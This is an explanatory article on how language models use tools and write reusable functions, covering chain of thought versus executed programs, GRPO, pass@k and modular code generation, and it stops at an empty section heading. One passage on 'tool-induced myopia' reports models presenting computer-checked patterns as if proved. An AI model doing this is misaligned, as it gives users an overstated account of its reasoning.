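# How Language Models Learn to Use Tools and Write Reusable Functions

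## What tools, functions and reasoning schemas are

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. After developers train it on a very large body of writing, including code, it can answer questions, solve mathematical problems and write software. It can usually reach an answer in more than one way. It can reason in words, write a program for a computer to run, or call software that somebody else wrote. It can also write a function (a named piece of program that takes inputs and returns an output) and call it again when a similar problem comes up. Researchers have compared these methods mostly on small and mid-sized open models, whose weights anyone can download, and on tasks whose answers a program can check.

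### How a model writes text and calls a tool

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often holds more than 50,000. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the model then repeats the calculation with the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of each token's probability given everything before it (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*). A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler picks less likely tokens, so the same question can get different answers on different attempts.

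A language model does arithmetic by predicting tokens, as it does with any other text. When it writes that 17 × 24 = 408, it predicts the digits 4, 0 and 8 rather than multiplying the way a calculator does. Tools are possible because every token in the text affects the ones that follow, even if the model didn't write it.

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng et al., 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model generates the call and its arguments (the inputs). Calculators, search engines and Python interpreters qualify. In the paper's example, a user asks about today's weather. The model writes "It is" and then the call `check_weather()`. A server runs the call and returns "sunny", which replaces the call in the text, and the model continues with "today".

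More recent systems keep the call and add the result after it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a loop in which a program around the model detects calls in the output, runs them, appends the results as text and has the model continue until it replies without a call. Models can also make calls while reasoning. One prompt in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model, allows up to 20 runs of Python code before the final answer.

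An interface description shows a model which tools it can call. It is structured text that gives each tool's name, purpose and parameters (the inputs it accepts), usually in JSON, a notation made of named fields. Models often write their calls in JSON too, but they can also write them as code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares JSON calls with short Python scripts that call the same functions. For example, to find the circumference of one shape and the area of another, a model writes either two separate JSON calls or one script containing both.

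### One problem in four schemas

A reasoning schema is the form a solution takes. For example, there are at least four forms of solution to the problem of finding the smallest whole number that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7 respectively.

A solution in words might run like this. The number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 or by 7, so it also leaves 2 when divided by 21. The candidates are 2, 23, 44 and so on. The number must leave 3 when divided by 5. Dividing 2 by 5 leaves 2, but dividing 23 by 5 leaves 3, so the answer is 23. Reasoning written out before the answer is called a chain of thought, a term from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

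The model can instead write a program that tries each number in turn:

```python
x = 0
while not (x % 3 == 2 and x % 5 == 3 and x % 7 == 2):
    x += 1
print(x)
```

The sign `%` gives the remainder of a division, and the program prints 23. A solution written as a program is called a program of thought. An interpreter can execute it, or the model can simulate it by working out the output itself, token by token. Simulation brings back the risk that the model mispredicts a digit. A solution can also alternate between words and programs. *ToRA* (2023), a study of mathematical problem solving, compares this format with reasoning in words only and in programs only.

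The loop above solves one problem, because its numbers are fixed in the code. A general function takes them as inputs:

```python
def smallest(remainders, moduli):
    x = 0
    while any(x % m != r for r, m in zip(remainders, moduli)):
        x += 1
    return x
```

The moduli are the numbers to divide by, and `smallest([2, 3, 2], [3, 5, 7])` returns 23. The same function can also be put together from smaller ones:

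```python
def fits(x, remainder, modulus):
    return x % modulus == remainder

def add_condition(x, step, remainder, modulus):
    while not fits(x, remainder, modulus):
        x += step
    return x, step * modulus

def smallest(remainders, moduli):
    x, step = 0, 1
    for r, m in zip(remainders, moduli):
        x, step = add_condition(x, step, r, m)
    return x
```

This is a modular program: separate functions, each with its own inputs, outputs and purpose. It meets the conditions one at a time. The first number that leaves 2 on division by 3 is 2. From there it moves in steps of 3, which keep that remainder, until it reaches 8, which leaves 3 on division by 5. Then it moves in steps of 15 and arrives at 23. It tests eight candidates on the way, where the plain search tests 24. (Prompting methods that push models towards such decomposition already exist; the survey *Code Reasoning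 for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists several.)

If the problem changes to remainders 1, 2 and 3 on division by 4, 5 and 7, the chain of thought is of little help, because its shortcut depended on two remainders being equal. The first program needs new numbers written into it. Either version of the function solves the new problem with one call, `smallest([1, 2, 3], [4, 5, 7])`, which returns 17. Here, reuse means calling a stored function on a problem other than the one it was written for, so the three calls to `add_condition` inside the first solution do not count.

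For a model to find the function later, something has to store it with an interface description, such as this one:

```json
{
  "name": "smallest",
  "description": "Smallest whole number with the given remainders. No two moduli may share a factor.",
  "parameters": {
    "remainders": "list of integers",
    "moduli": "list of integers, in the same order"
  }
}
```

The warning about shared factors matters because a function that solves the problem it was written for can still fail on a later one. For remainders 1, 3 and 1 on division by 4, 6 and 5, the plain search returns 21, which is correct. The modular version takes steps that are too long, because 4 and 6 share the factor 2, so it returns 81 and raises no error.

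Tool creation means writing a function and a description of its interface for use on later problems. A library is a collection of these functions that the model can draw on. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) survey AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, and describe such libraries as one way for an agent to improve without changing its weights. Some agents also load skill packages, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a kind of task.

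### Three meanings of "schema"

Papers in this field use the word "schema" for different things. Some use it as above, to mean the form of a solution. In work on tool calling, a "function schema" is the JSON text that this reference calls an interface description.

The oldest of the three meanings of "schema" comes from cognitive psychology, where schemata are mental templates that guide perception, understanding and reasoning. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) borrow the term in *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models*, citing Bartlett and Rumelhart among others. Their "thinking schemata" are patterns within a model's reasoning. They measure these by counting candidate answers and changes of approach, which are often marked by words like "alternatively". A model could change approach often and produce many candidate answers while writing only chains of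 thought.

Sometimes the same schema specifies both the output format and the form of the solution. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a JSON schema requires the model to fill in a field called "thought" and then one called "answer".

### How models learn from examples and from their own attempts

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. In the first and longest phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it in the same way on a smaller set of problems with example solutions, making each token of a solution more probable given the tokens before it. If the examples contain full reasoning, the model learns to produce the reasoning along with the answer. If they contain tool calls, Lambert notes, developers typically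 train the model to predict the calls but not the tool's output.

People can write the example solutions, but a stronger model often does. Training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger model (the teacher) is called distillation. In an older, narrower sense, distillation means training the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over the next token. Developers can discard the teacher's wrong answers before training, but the student still learns from the forms of solution the teacher used, so the choice of teacher partly determines which schemas the student learns.

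A known weakness of imitation is that the student trains by continuing text the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own. An early mistake can therefore lead to a situation that none of the training examples covered.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts. The model tries a problem, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. A checkable reward is one that a program can compute, such as 1 if the final answer is 23 and 0 otherwise, or, for code, 1 if the code passes its tests. A reward based only on the final answer gives all four solutions above the same score. It also rewards correct answers reached by luck. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in correct answers and found that two had got there by coincidence.

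The usual method is the policy gradient ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained). For each token in an attempt, the training program computes the small change in the weights that would make that token more probable. It then multiplies this change by the attempt's score and applies the result, which makes the attempt more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) shows that supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula, with example solutions in place of the model's own attempts and every score set to 1.

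*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which many later studies of reasoning and tool use adopted. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO samples a group of G attempts at the same problem and uses their average instead. The score of attempt i, called its advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

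where rᵢ is the attempt's reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the attempt gets the same advantage. The full method also limits how far one update can move the model, and the original version penalises drift from a reference copy.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the remainder problem and four are correct. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct attempts score +1 and wrong ones −1. If only one attempt is correct, it scores about +2.65 and the other seven about −0.38 each. Without dividing by the standard deviation, that one success would score +0.875, compared with +0.5 for each success when four are correct. The division therefore gives extra weight both to problems the model nearly always fails and to those it nearly always solves. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division to remove this bias. Lambert points out a drawback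 of dropping it, which is that a single success on a hard problem may be what the model most needs to learn from.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. This form of training works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, which is one reason developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning.

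### Measuring success over several attempts

Since attempts vary, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Making exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, sample a larger number n, count the correct ones, c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

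averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With ten attempts, two of them correct, and k = 5, the fraction is 56/252 and pass@5 is about 0.78. A tempting shortcut takes the success rate of 0.2 and computes 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, which gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. At k = 1 the formula is simply the share of correct attempts, and recent work such as *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still uses it.

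The choice of k can change the score greatly. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues tested on 164 programming problems, solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. Pass@k at large k measures coverage, the share of problems a model can solve at least once in many attempts. It assumes that something can pick out the correct attempt. For a version of Codex with further training, at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests on 77.5% of problems, but the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token passed on only 44.5%.

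Coverage also needs careful interpretation when answers are short enough to guess. The answer to the first remainder problem must be a whole number from 0 to 104, so 100 random guesses in that range would include the correct answer, 23, about 62% of the time.

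## Chain of thought compared with writing and running a program

Chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, left the model to do all its arithmetic in the text. In November of that year, two groups proposed having the model write a program and an interpreter do the arithmetic. In *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), models wrote Python programs in place of worked steps. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) used much the same method and reported an average gain of around 12% over chain of thought on eight datasets of word problems and financial questions.

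Gao and colleagues compared programs with chains of thought in the same model, Codex. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, programs solved 72.0% and chains of thought 65.6%. The researchers then made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Programs solved 61.2% of these questions and chains of thought 23.1%. To find out why, the researchers compared the model's written reasoning on 25 questions with and without the large number. In 16 of them the wording was nearly identical, so the model had mostly set up the problem the same way and then got the arithmetic wrong. Sampling many solutions and taking the most common answer can also remove some errors without a program. With 40 solutions per GSM8K question, programs scored 80.4% and chains of thought 78.0%, which cut the programs' lead from 6.4 points to 2.4.

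### Whether a tool extends what a model can solve

If an interpreter only prevented slips, enough attempts in words would eventually match it. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer a formal argument that it does more. They start from a model's support, which is the set of all texts y that the model can produce in response to a prompt x:

supp(p) = {y : p(y | x) > 0}

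They next assume, following Wu and colleagues, that reinforcement learning on text alone cannot enlarge the model's support. Training rewards only the model's own attempts, so a solution with probability zero never earns a reward and its probability stays at zero. On this view, reinforcement learning shifts probability between solutions that the model could already write.

A tool changes this because its output enters the text whether or not the model would have predicted it. Lin and Xu's proof uses a random oracle, which returns a random string of m bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated. Suppose a correct solution has to contain the oracle's answer. A model that can call the oracle writes this solution with some probability p. Without the oracle, the same model has to guess all m bits, so its probability is p × 2⁻ᵐ, or about 10⁻⁷⁸ when p = 0.1 and m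 = 256.

Using zero probability as the dividing line is a problem because language models compute token probabilities with softmax, a function whose outputs are never exactly zero. Every finite text that the vocabulary can spell therefore has some probability, however small, and is already in the support of a text-only model. The premise about reinforcement learning is then trivially true, and a tool cannot add any text to the support.

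Lin and Xu do not name this objection, but their main theorem gets round it by replacing zero with a threshold ε:

supp_ε(p) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ ε}

A solution with probability ε takes about 1/ε attempts to appear, so a threshold of, say, one in a million roughly separates what sampling can find from what it can't. The solution with p = 0.1 is above this threshold, and the 256-bit guess is far below it. This answers the objection but weakens the claim, which is now that the tool makes extremely unlikely solutions practical to find, not that it makes impossible ones possible.

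Setting the threshold above zero also weakens other parts of the argument. According to the theorem, a model with the tool can reach every solution that the text-only model can. The proof relies on the fact that a model can always ignore its tool, which is enough only when the threshold is zero. A model that calls Python in most of its attempts has less probability left for solutions in words, so a solution that was just above ε can fall below it. The premise about reinforcement learning also no longer follows by logic alone. All solutions share the model's weights, so rewarding one makes similar ones more likely, and training could lift a rare solution over the threshold, though experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

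A random oracle also differs from Python in that it has no algorithm, whereas a model could in principle write out the steps of anything Python computes. Lin and Xu deal with this by adding a token budget, B, which limits the total number of tokens in the prompt, the model's text and everything that passes to and from the tool. A strategy is feasible if at least one text that carries it out has a probability above zero and fits within B. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, but narrating the checks one at a time takes at least ten million. For any fixed budget, there is a problem size at which the program still fits but the narration doesn't. Softmax doesn't change this, because the narration is ruled out by its length.

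This version of the argument seems more useful, but it has limits. It compares ways of carrying out the same strategy, and a different strategy may reach the same answer. For example, a model can't add up the numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 one by one in words, but it can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 and finish in a line. The size of the input also matters. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of equations with a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, which a single line of Python solves. But the matrix has a million entries, and if they have to appear in the prompt, they use up the budget with or without a tool. Running a program therefore has the largest advantage when a problem can be stated briefly but takes many steps to compute.

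Lin and Xu also ran an experiment. They used reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to use Python. They then sampled 256 answers from this model and from a text-only baseline for each of 512 olympiad-level problems. With one attempt, the model with Python solved 51.3% of the problems and the text-only model 35.9%. With 256 attempts the figures were 82.0% and 68.4%, so extra attempts did not close the gap. Of the 512 problems, 15.4% were solved only by the model with Python and 1.8% only by the text-only model. Part of the gap may come from the training rather than from Python, because the text-only baseline appears to be Qwen3-8B without the reinforcement learning.

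In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the tool from that of training. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without code execution, both before and after reinforcement learning with Python. Code execution raised pass@k substantially on all four test sets. At large k, however, the highest score came from the model before reinforcement learning, with a prompt inviting it to use Python. The interpreter widened the range of problems the model could solve, and reinforcement learning then narrowed that range somewhat, much as other researchers have found for training on text alone.

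### Running the code and only writing it

Running a program gives exact results. Writing one could also help by itself, if the notation leads the model to lay out the problem more clearly. Researchers can separate these effects by having a model write programs without running them.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, used a puzzle about a hidden formula that takes bits as input and combines many terms into one output bit. The model sees the terms found so far, along with 32 examples of inputs and outputs, and has to find the next term. That term depends on 3 of 12 variables, which leaves 220 candidates, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time. The term can be found by calculating what the known terms contribute to each output, removing that contribution, and looking for the three variables that explain what is left. As the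 number of known terms grows, the calculation gets longer but the method stays the same.

Without tools, the commercial models Opus 4.8 and Sol 5.6 solved 6 and 10 out of 10 puzzles, respectively, when given 15 known terms, and 0 and 1 out of 100 when given 255. When they could run code, they solved 49 and 44 out of 50 puzzles with 255 known terms. Four of Sol's six failures were server errors.

The researchers then tested the notation by itself in two smaller open models, the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Thinking. Each model first solved a puzzle with 31 known terms by running a program. The researchers left the program and its output in view, turned off execution and asked for the next term. Accuracy was 0.2% for the smaller model and 0.4% for the larger, no better than guessing, and three chances to revise did not help. The models could not reliably carry out a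 correct program themselves, but this is an extreme case because the puzzle consists almost entirely of long, exact calculation.

In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the schemas on ordinary word problems. A teacher model, usually Gemma-3 27B, solved the GSM8K training questions in 14 styles, including bare answers, explanations of a sentence or two, ordinary chains of thought, plans followed by solutions, and programs. The researchers discarded solutions with wrong answers, which left between 6,200 and 7,500 examples per style. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on each style separately.

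Programs appear in two of the styles, executed and simulated. In the simulated style the model works through its code line by line, noting for instance that `may_sales` is 48/2, which is 24. The tests were GSM8K's own test questions and five variants that differ from the training data. Three of the variants come from GSM-Symbolic, which generates new versions of questions from templates at increasing difficulty. GSM-IC adds irrelevant sentences, and GSM-Hard is the set with large numbers from 2022. The 4B model scored as follows, in percent:

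| Test set | Executed programs | Simulated programs | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.8 | 64.8 | 67.5 |
| GSM-Symbolic, main | 63.6 | 53.8 | 56.8 |
| GSM-Symbolic, harder | 48.2 | 39.7 | 42.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic, hardest | 18.8 | 15.1 | 16.4 |
| GSM-IC | 63.3 | 63.4 | 78.6 |
| GSM-Hard | 42.2 | 26.2 | 26.5 |
| Geometric mean of the five variants | 43.4 | 35.1 | 38.2 |

Executed programs scored 16 points higher than simulated ones on GSM-Hard and 4 to 10 points higher on the GSM-Symbolic sets, but no higher on GSM8K or GSM-IC. These differences only roughly measure the effect of execution, because the simulated solutions are about twice as long as the executed ones and the two training sets differ in size. Program notation without execution didn't help, since simulated programs scored below chain of thought on every test set, by 15 points on GSM-IC and by 3 or less elsewhere.

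Executing programs also helped the 1B model, which scored 10.7% on GSM-Hard with execution and a little over 4% with either alternative. The earlier results for irrelevant sentences did not hold for this model, which did much better on GSM-IC with simulated programs (59.6%) than with chain of thought (44.7%). The evidence is therefore too mixed to conclude that code makes models easier to distract.

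Outside the training distribution, about two thirds of the 4B model's lead with executed programs over chain of thought comes from GSM-Hard, a test set with large numbers. Without GSM-Hard, the model's geometric means are 43.7 for executed programs, 41.9 for chain of thought and 37.8 for simulated programs, and the lead of executed programs over chain of thought shrinks from 5.2 points to 1.8. Executed programs are still 2 to 7 points ahead on all three GSM-Symbolic sets, but they are 15 points behind on GSM-IC, so chain of thought could easily come out ahead on a benchmark with a different mix of variants.

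Prasad and colleagues' main aim was to explain why some styles teach a model better than others. Their explanation uses intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of trainable parameters with which the model reaches a set accuracy:

d_int = min{d : A(d) ≥ τ}

Here d is the number of trainable parameters, A(d) is the model's training accuracy with d trainable parameters, and τ is the target accuracy. The researchers varied d using LoRA, a method that freezes each weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the new matrix is W₀ + BA. A 2,000 × 2,000 matrix has 4 million entries, but if B has one column and A has one row, training changes only 4,000 numbers. Adding columns to B and the same number of rows to A increases d. For the 4B model, they tried 30 values of d, with a target of 63.0%.

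The idea is that a good style of solution makes the step from question to answer easier to learn, even though the model must produce more text. The results support this. Ordinary chain of thought needed 2.05 million parameters and explanations of one or two sentences needed 3.92 million, while answers alone needed 5.2 billion. Across the 14 styles, those with lower intrinsic dimension tended to have higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in the 4B model and 0.75 in the 1B model (1 would be perfect agreement). Solution length predicted little. Replacing half of the chains of thought with wrong ones raised the intrinsic dimension from 2.05 million to 257 million and lowered overall accuracy from 42.0% to 29.2%.

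In the 4B model, executed and simulated programs have the same intrinsic dimension, 1.49 million, although their accuracy on the variants differs by 8 points. This is probably because the measure relies on training questions, whose numbers are mostly small enough for the model to handle without an interpreter. The measure therefore doesn't capture how much execution helps with larger numbers. It is also fairly coarse, since the 30 sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from well under a million parameters to several billion, and 1.49 million and 2.05 million are roughly neighbouring steps. In the 1B model, however, the intrinsic dimension is 1.03 million for executed programs and 7.34 million for simulated ones.

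### Code compared with training for long reasoning

Developers have also improved reasoning in words by using reinforcement learning to train models that write long chains of thought. In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) asked whether ordinary instruction-tuned models could perform as well as these reasoning models if they could run Python. Their method, CodeAdapt, lets a model alternate between words and code for up to ten turns, with two worked examples in the prompt.

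The model produces the examples itself. It makes six attempts at each of five practice problems. The three best attempts at each problem are then used, one at a time, as the example in a prompt for the other four problems. The two attempts that help most, taken from different problems, become the examples for the real test. This process takes 90 attempts per task and doesn't change the model's weights.

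Zhang and colleagues tested four pairs of models on eight tasks. With CodeAdapt, DeepSeek V3 averaged 67.2 against 54.7 for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B also beat their counterparts, by 10.9 and 4.5 points. Qwen 3 30B Instruct lost to its reasoning version, 59.6 to 63.8. The averages over the four pairs differ widely by task:

| Task | Chain of thought | Code, no examples | CodeAdapt | Reasoning models |
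|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following instructions) | 35.2 | 41.1 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Collie (writing under constraints) | 26.5 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
| MuSR (reading comprehension) | 56.2 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Creativity (listing unrelated words) | 76.1 | 73.8 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Typos (correcting a text) | 52.3 | 46.9 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 39.7 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
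| AIME (competition mathematics) | 35.0 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 51.2 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Access to code alone helped little. It raised the mean over the eight tasks from 46.6 to 48.3, and scores fell on four of them. Worked examples in words also helped little, raising DeepSeek V3's mean from 44.7 to 50.1, compared with 70.1 for code and examples together. In Countdown, where the model must combine the numbers 1 to 10 into a target, DeepSeek V3 solved 22.1% of problems in words, 12.6% with code, and 71.6% with code and examples. It could evidently write a suitable search program, but it seldom did so without first seeing an example.

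The study shows that code and a handful of practice problems can often replace reasoning training. Zhang and colleagues put the cost at under $25 per model for all eight tasks. The study doesn't show that code beats reasoning training, because the reasoning models had neither Python nor examples. Newer systems such as *DeepSeek-V3.2* combine code with reasoning training.

Code can also make solutions much shorter. On three sets of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model that Bai and colleagues trained with Python averaged 34.4% with about 1,700 tokens per response. A model of the same size that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek R1 averaged 44.7% but used about 13,800 tokens. The Python model typically wrote a short outline and then a program, whereas the other model tried several approaches and repeatedly rechecked its work.

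### When access to a tool makes reasoning worse

Zhang and colleagues' results without examples show that a tool can lower accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a single such case, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had Python available for a competition problem and took a long, inefficient route to a wrong answer. The paper attributes this to the model's lack of training with the tool. *ToolLibGen* (2025), a study of tool creation, also found that writing programs did not always beat chain of thought.

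Using a code interpreter may improve a model's answers while making its reasoning worse. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. They used 1,000 of them to test seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with and without a code interpreter. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the tool. The remaining comparisons covered only solutions with correct answers. GPT-5, used as a judge, rated the solution without the tool as better in 52.4% of comparisons. Solutions with the tool left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solutions, against 46.2% without it. A model trained to score individual steps also gave solutions with the tool a lower score, 71.1 against 76.7.

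Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call the problem "tool-induced myopia". In the typical case, a model checks many examples by computer and presents the pattern as if it had proved it. One solution that Lin and Xu print comes close to this. The task was to count the pairs of whole numbers m and n, up to 100, for which a polygon with m sides of one length and n sides of another fits in a certain circle. The model first did the mathematical work of reducing the geometry to an equation. It then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs by looking for a change of sign between a few fixed points, and reported a count of 940. It never showed that this test finds every solution.

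The evidence for a general decline is weaker than these examples suggest. The average differences are small, and the judge preferred the solutions written with the tool for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the models whose accuracy improved most. Counting missing steps penalises any valid solution that uses a different method from the reference solution. The gap grew with the number of tool calls, but harder problems probably lead to more calls, and to weaker derivations even without the tool. A manual check confirmed the fault in about 55% of the solutions that the measures had flagged as high-risk. The fault matters a good deal to a student or anyone who wants a proof, but if the answer is right, it doesn't matter to a user who only needs the number.

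A program can also run without errors and still lead to a wrong answer. Bai and colleagues examined 960 responses to 60 competition problems and found that in 36.0% of the wrong responses, all the code had run successfully. Their figures imply that a response was correct about 49% of the time when all its code ran, compared with about 26% when some of the code failed. Error messages sometimes helped by prompting the model to revise its approach, and 39.4% of the correct responses contained code that had failed.

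Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, compared how three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters used an interpreter to solve a set of symbolic problems. The strongest, Qwen3-8B, solved 66.5% of the problems and abandoned a failed approach for another in 44% of its responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 36.2% and changed approach in 9% of its responses, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 10.3% and changed approach in 7%. Qwen3-8B also checked its results and worked backwards from the goal more often than the other two. All three models regularly split problems into parts, so this habit did not distinguish them.

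These differences might only reflect that Qwen3-8B is a better model. To test whether the behaviours themselves help, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite training solutions to include them. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 49.5% on three mathematics tests, up from 44.7% with the original solutions. A version of Qwen2.5 specialised in code gained about one point, but Qwen3-8B dropped from 74.0% to 65.6%. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on much shorter solutions disrupted the model's existing reasoning patterns, and note that it used words such as "wait" and "check" less often. Checking and backtracking therefore seem worth teaching to models that lack them, but copying them from another model can harm a model that already has them.

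### Which tasks favour which schema

Executed programs do best when a problem is easy to turn into a procedure and the procedure is long or exact. Prasad and colleagues trained the 4B Gemma model on converting numbers between bases, counting animals' legs and rotating matrices. On new problems of the same difficulty, it scored 96.7% with executed programs and 57.7% with chain of thought. On harder versions and unfamiliar tasks of a similar kind, the scores were 63.7% and 11.7%. A program for rotating a small matrix works unchanged on a large one, whereas a chain of thought has to move every entry separately and can go wrong at each. Gao and colleagues found the same tendency in Codex in 2022. In a task that asks, for example, how many objects in a list are vegetables, the model still had to know what a vegetable is, but Python could do the adding. Codex scored 96.7% on this task with programs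 and 73.0% with chain of thought.

Code can also help with writing when a program can check the result. The Collie task, for example, asks for a paragraph whose sentences end with particular words. The model writes a draft in ordinary language, a few lines of Python test the endings, and the model corrects the sentences that fail. Models are unreliable at counting and locating words in their own output, but this is easy to do in Python, which probably explains much of CodeAdapt's lead on Collie and IFBench.

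A program can do much less when a task depends on understanding a text. With CodeAdapt, Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely used code for MuSR's reading comprehension questions. It scored 60.6% on them, compared with 58.1% when it had worked examples but no code, which was not a statistically significant difference. For correcting typos, prompting with examples in words scored 82.2%, compared with 72.4% for CodeAdapt. The same model did around 80% of its reasoning in code on Zebra puzzles, whose clues about who lives where and owns what translate directly into conditions that a program can use in a search.

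Competition mathematics falls in between, because the hard part is often finding a method. On AIME problems, Gemini did only about 20% of its reasoning in code, and the reasoning models beat CodeAdapt by 23 points. Bai and colleagues found that Python brought large gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but very little in geometry, even after reinforcement learning. A geometry problem usually requires the right construction, and exact arithmetic doesn't help if the model sets up the figure wrongly. Lin and Xu's results are more favourable to code. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each of their 512 problems lends itself to computation, and even in the lowest-rated group, the model with Python was about 9 points ahead after 256 attempts. On some of these problems, it used short programs to test a guess before looking for an argument. But when Lin and Xu trained the model to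 call Python earlier, average calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3 and accuracy stayed the same.

On some tasks, a model can do better by answering directly than by writing an explanation or a program first. Prasad and colleagues also trained the 4B model on rotating coloured cubes, continuing number sequences and counting rectangles. Across easy, hard and unfamiliar problems, it averaged 49.8% with answers alone, 42.2% with short explanations, 39.7% with executed programs and 38.8% with full chains of thought. Answers alone also had the lowest intrinsic dimension, at 0.40 million parameters, which suggests that the written steps were harder to learn than the answers on these tasks.

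## Splitting one problem into several functions

In modular code generation, a model first plans how to divide a problem among several functions, giving each one a signature (its name, inputs and output) and a short description. It then implements the functions and joins them into a program. For the remainder problem, the plan would describe `fits`, `add_condition` and `smallest` and leave their bodies empty.

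By default, models split a problem into few functions. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud et al., 2026) analysed 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.40 functions per program on easy problems and 1.68 on hard ones, although its programs for the hard problems had about three times as many lines of code.

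### Early methods

In *Parsel* (Zelikman, Huang and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 sketched a solution in words and Codex turned the sketch into function descriptions. Codex then wrote several versions of each function, and a search program tried combinations until one passed the problem's tests. This method solved 25.5% of the hardest problems in APPS, a large set of programming problems with tests, compared with 14.5% for the best earlier result. The sketches alone don't explain the gain, since Codex solved only 6% of a sample of 100 problems when it wrote whole Python programs from them. The weak point was the division into functions. When one of the researchers, an experienced competitive programmer, wrote the descriptions for ten problems, Parsel solved five, compared with two when the models wrote them.

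*CodeChain* (Le, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reused functions from earlier attempts at a problem in later attempts at the same problem. GPT-3.5 wrote 20 modular programs per problem. A filter kept those that passed a few public tests, and a clustering algorithm picked typical functions from them. GPT-3.5 then wrote new programs with these functions in the prompt. On validation problems from APPS, asking for modular programs lowered the share of correct attempts from 26.0% to 22.4%, but one round of revision raised it to 35.1%. Revising with whole filtered programs in the prompt, instead of selected functions, gave 30.2%, so much of the gain came from the filter.

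In *MoTCoder*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained models on modular code. In a later version of the paper, they used GPT-4o to rewrite solutions to competition problems as separate functions, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on the rewrites. Its score on APPS rose from 32.2% to 34.7%, whereas fine-tuning on the original solutions lowered it to 27.7%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the functions, because GPT-4o also improved variable names and added comments. The trained model's programs with more functions had lower accuracy on easy problems and higher accuracy on the hardest ones.

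### How DecompRL recombines functions

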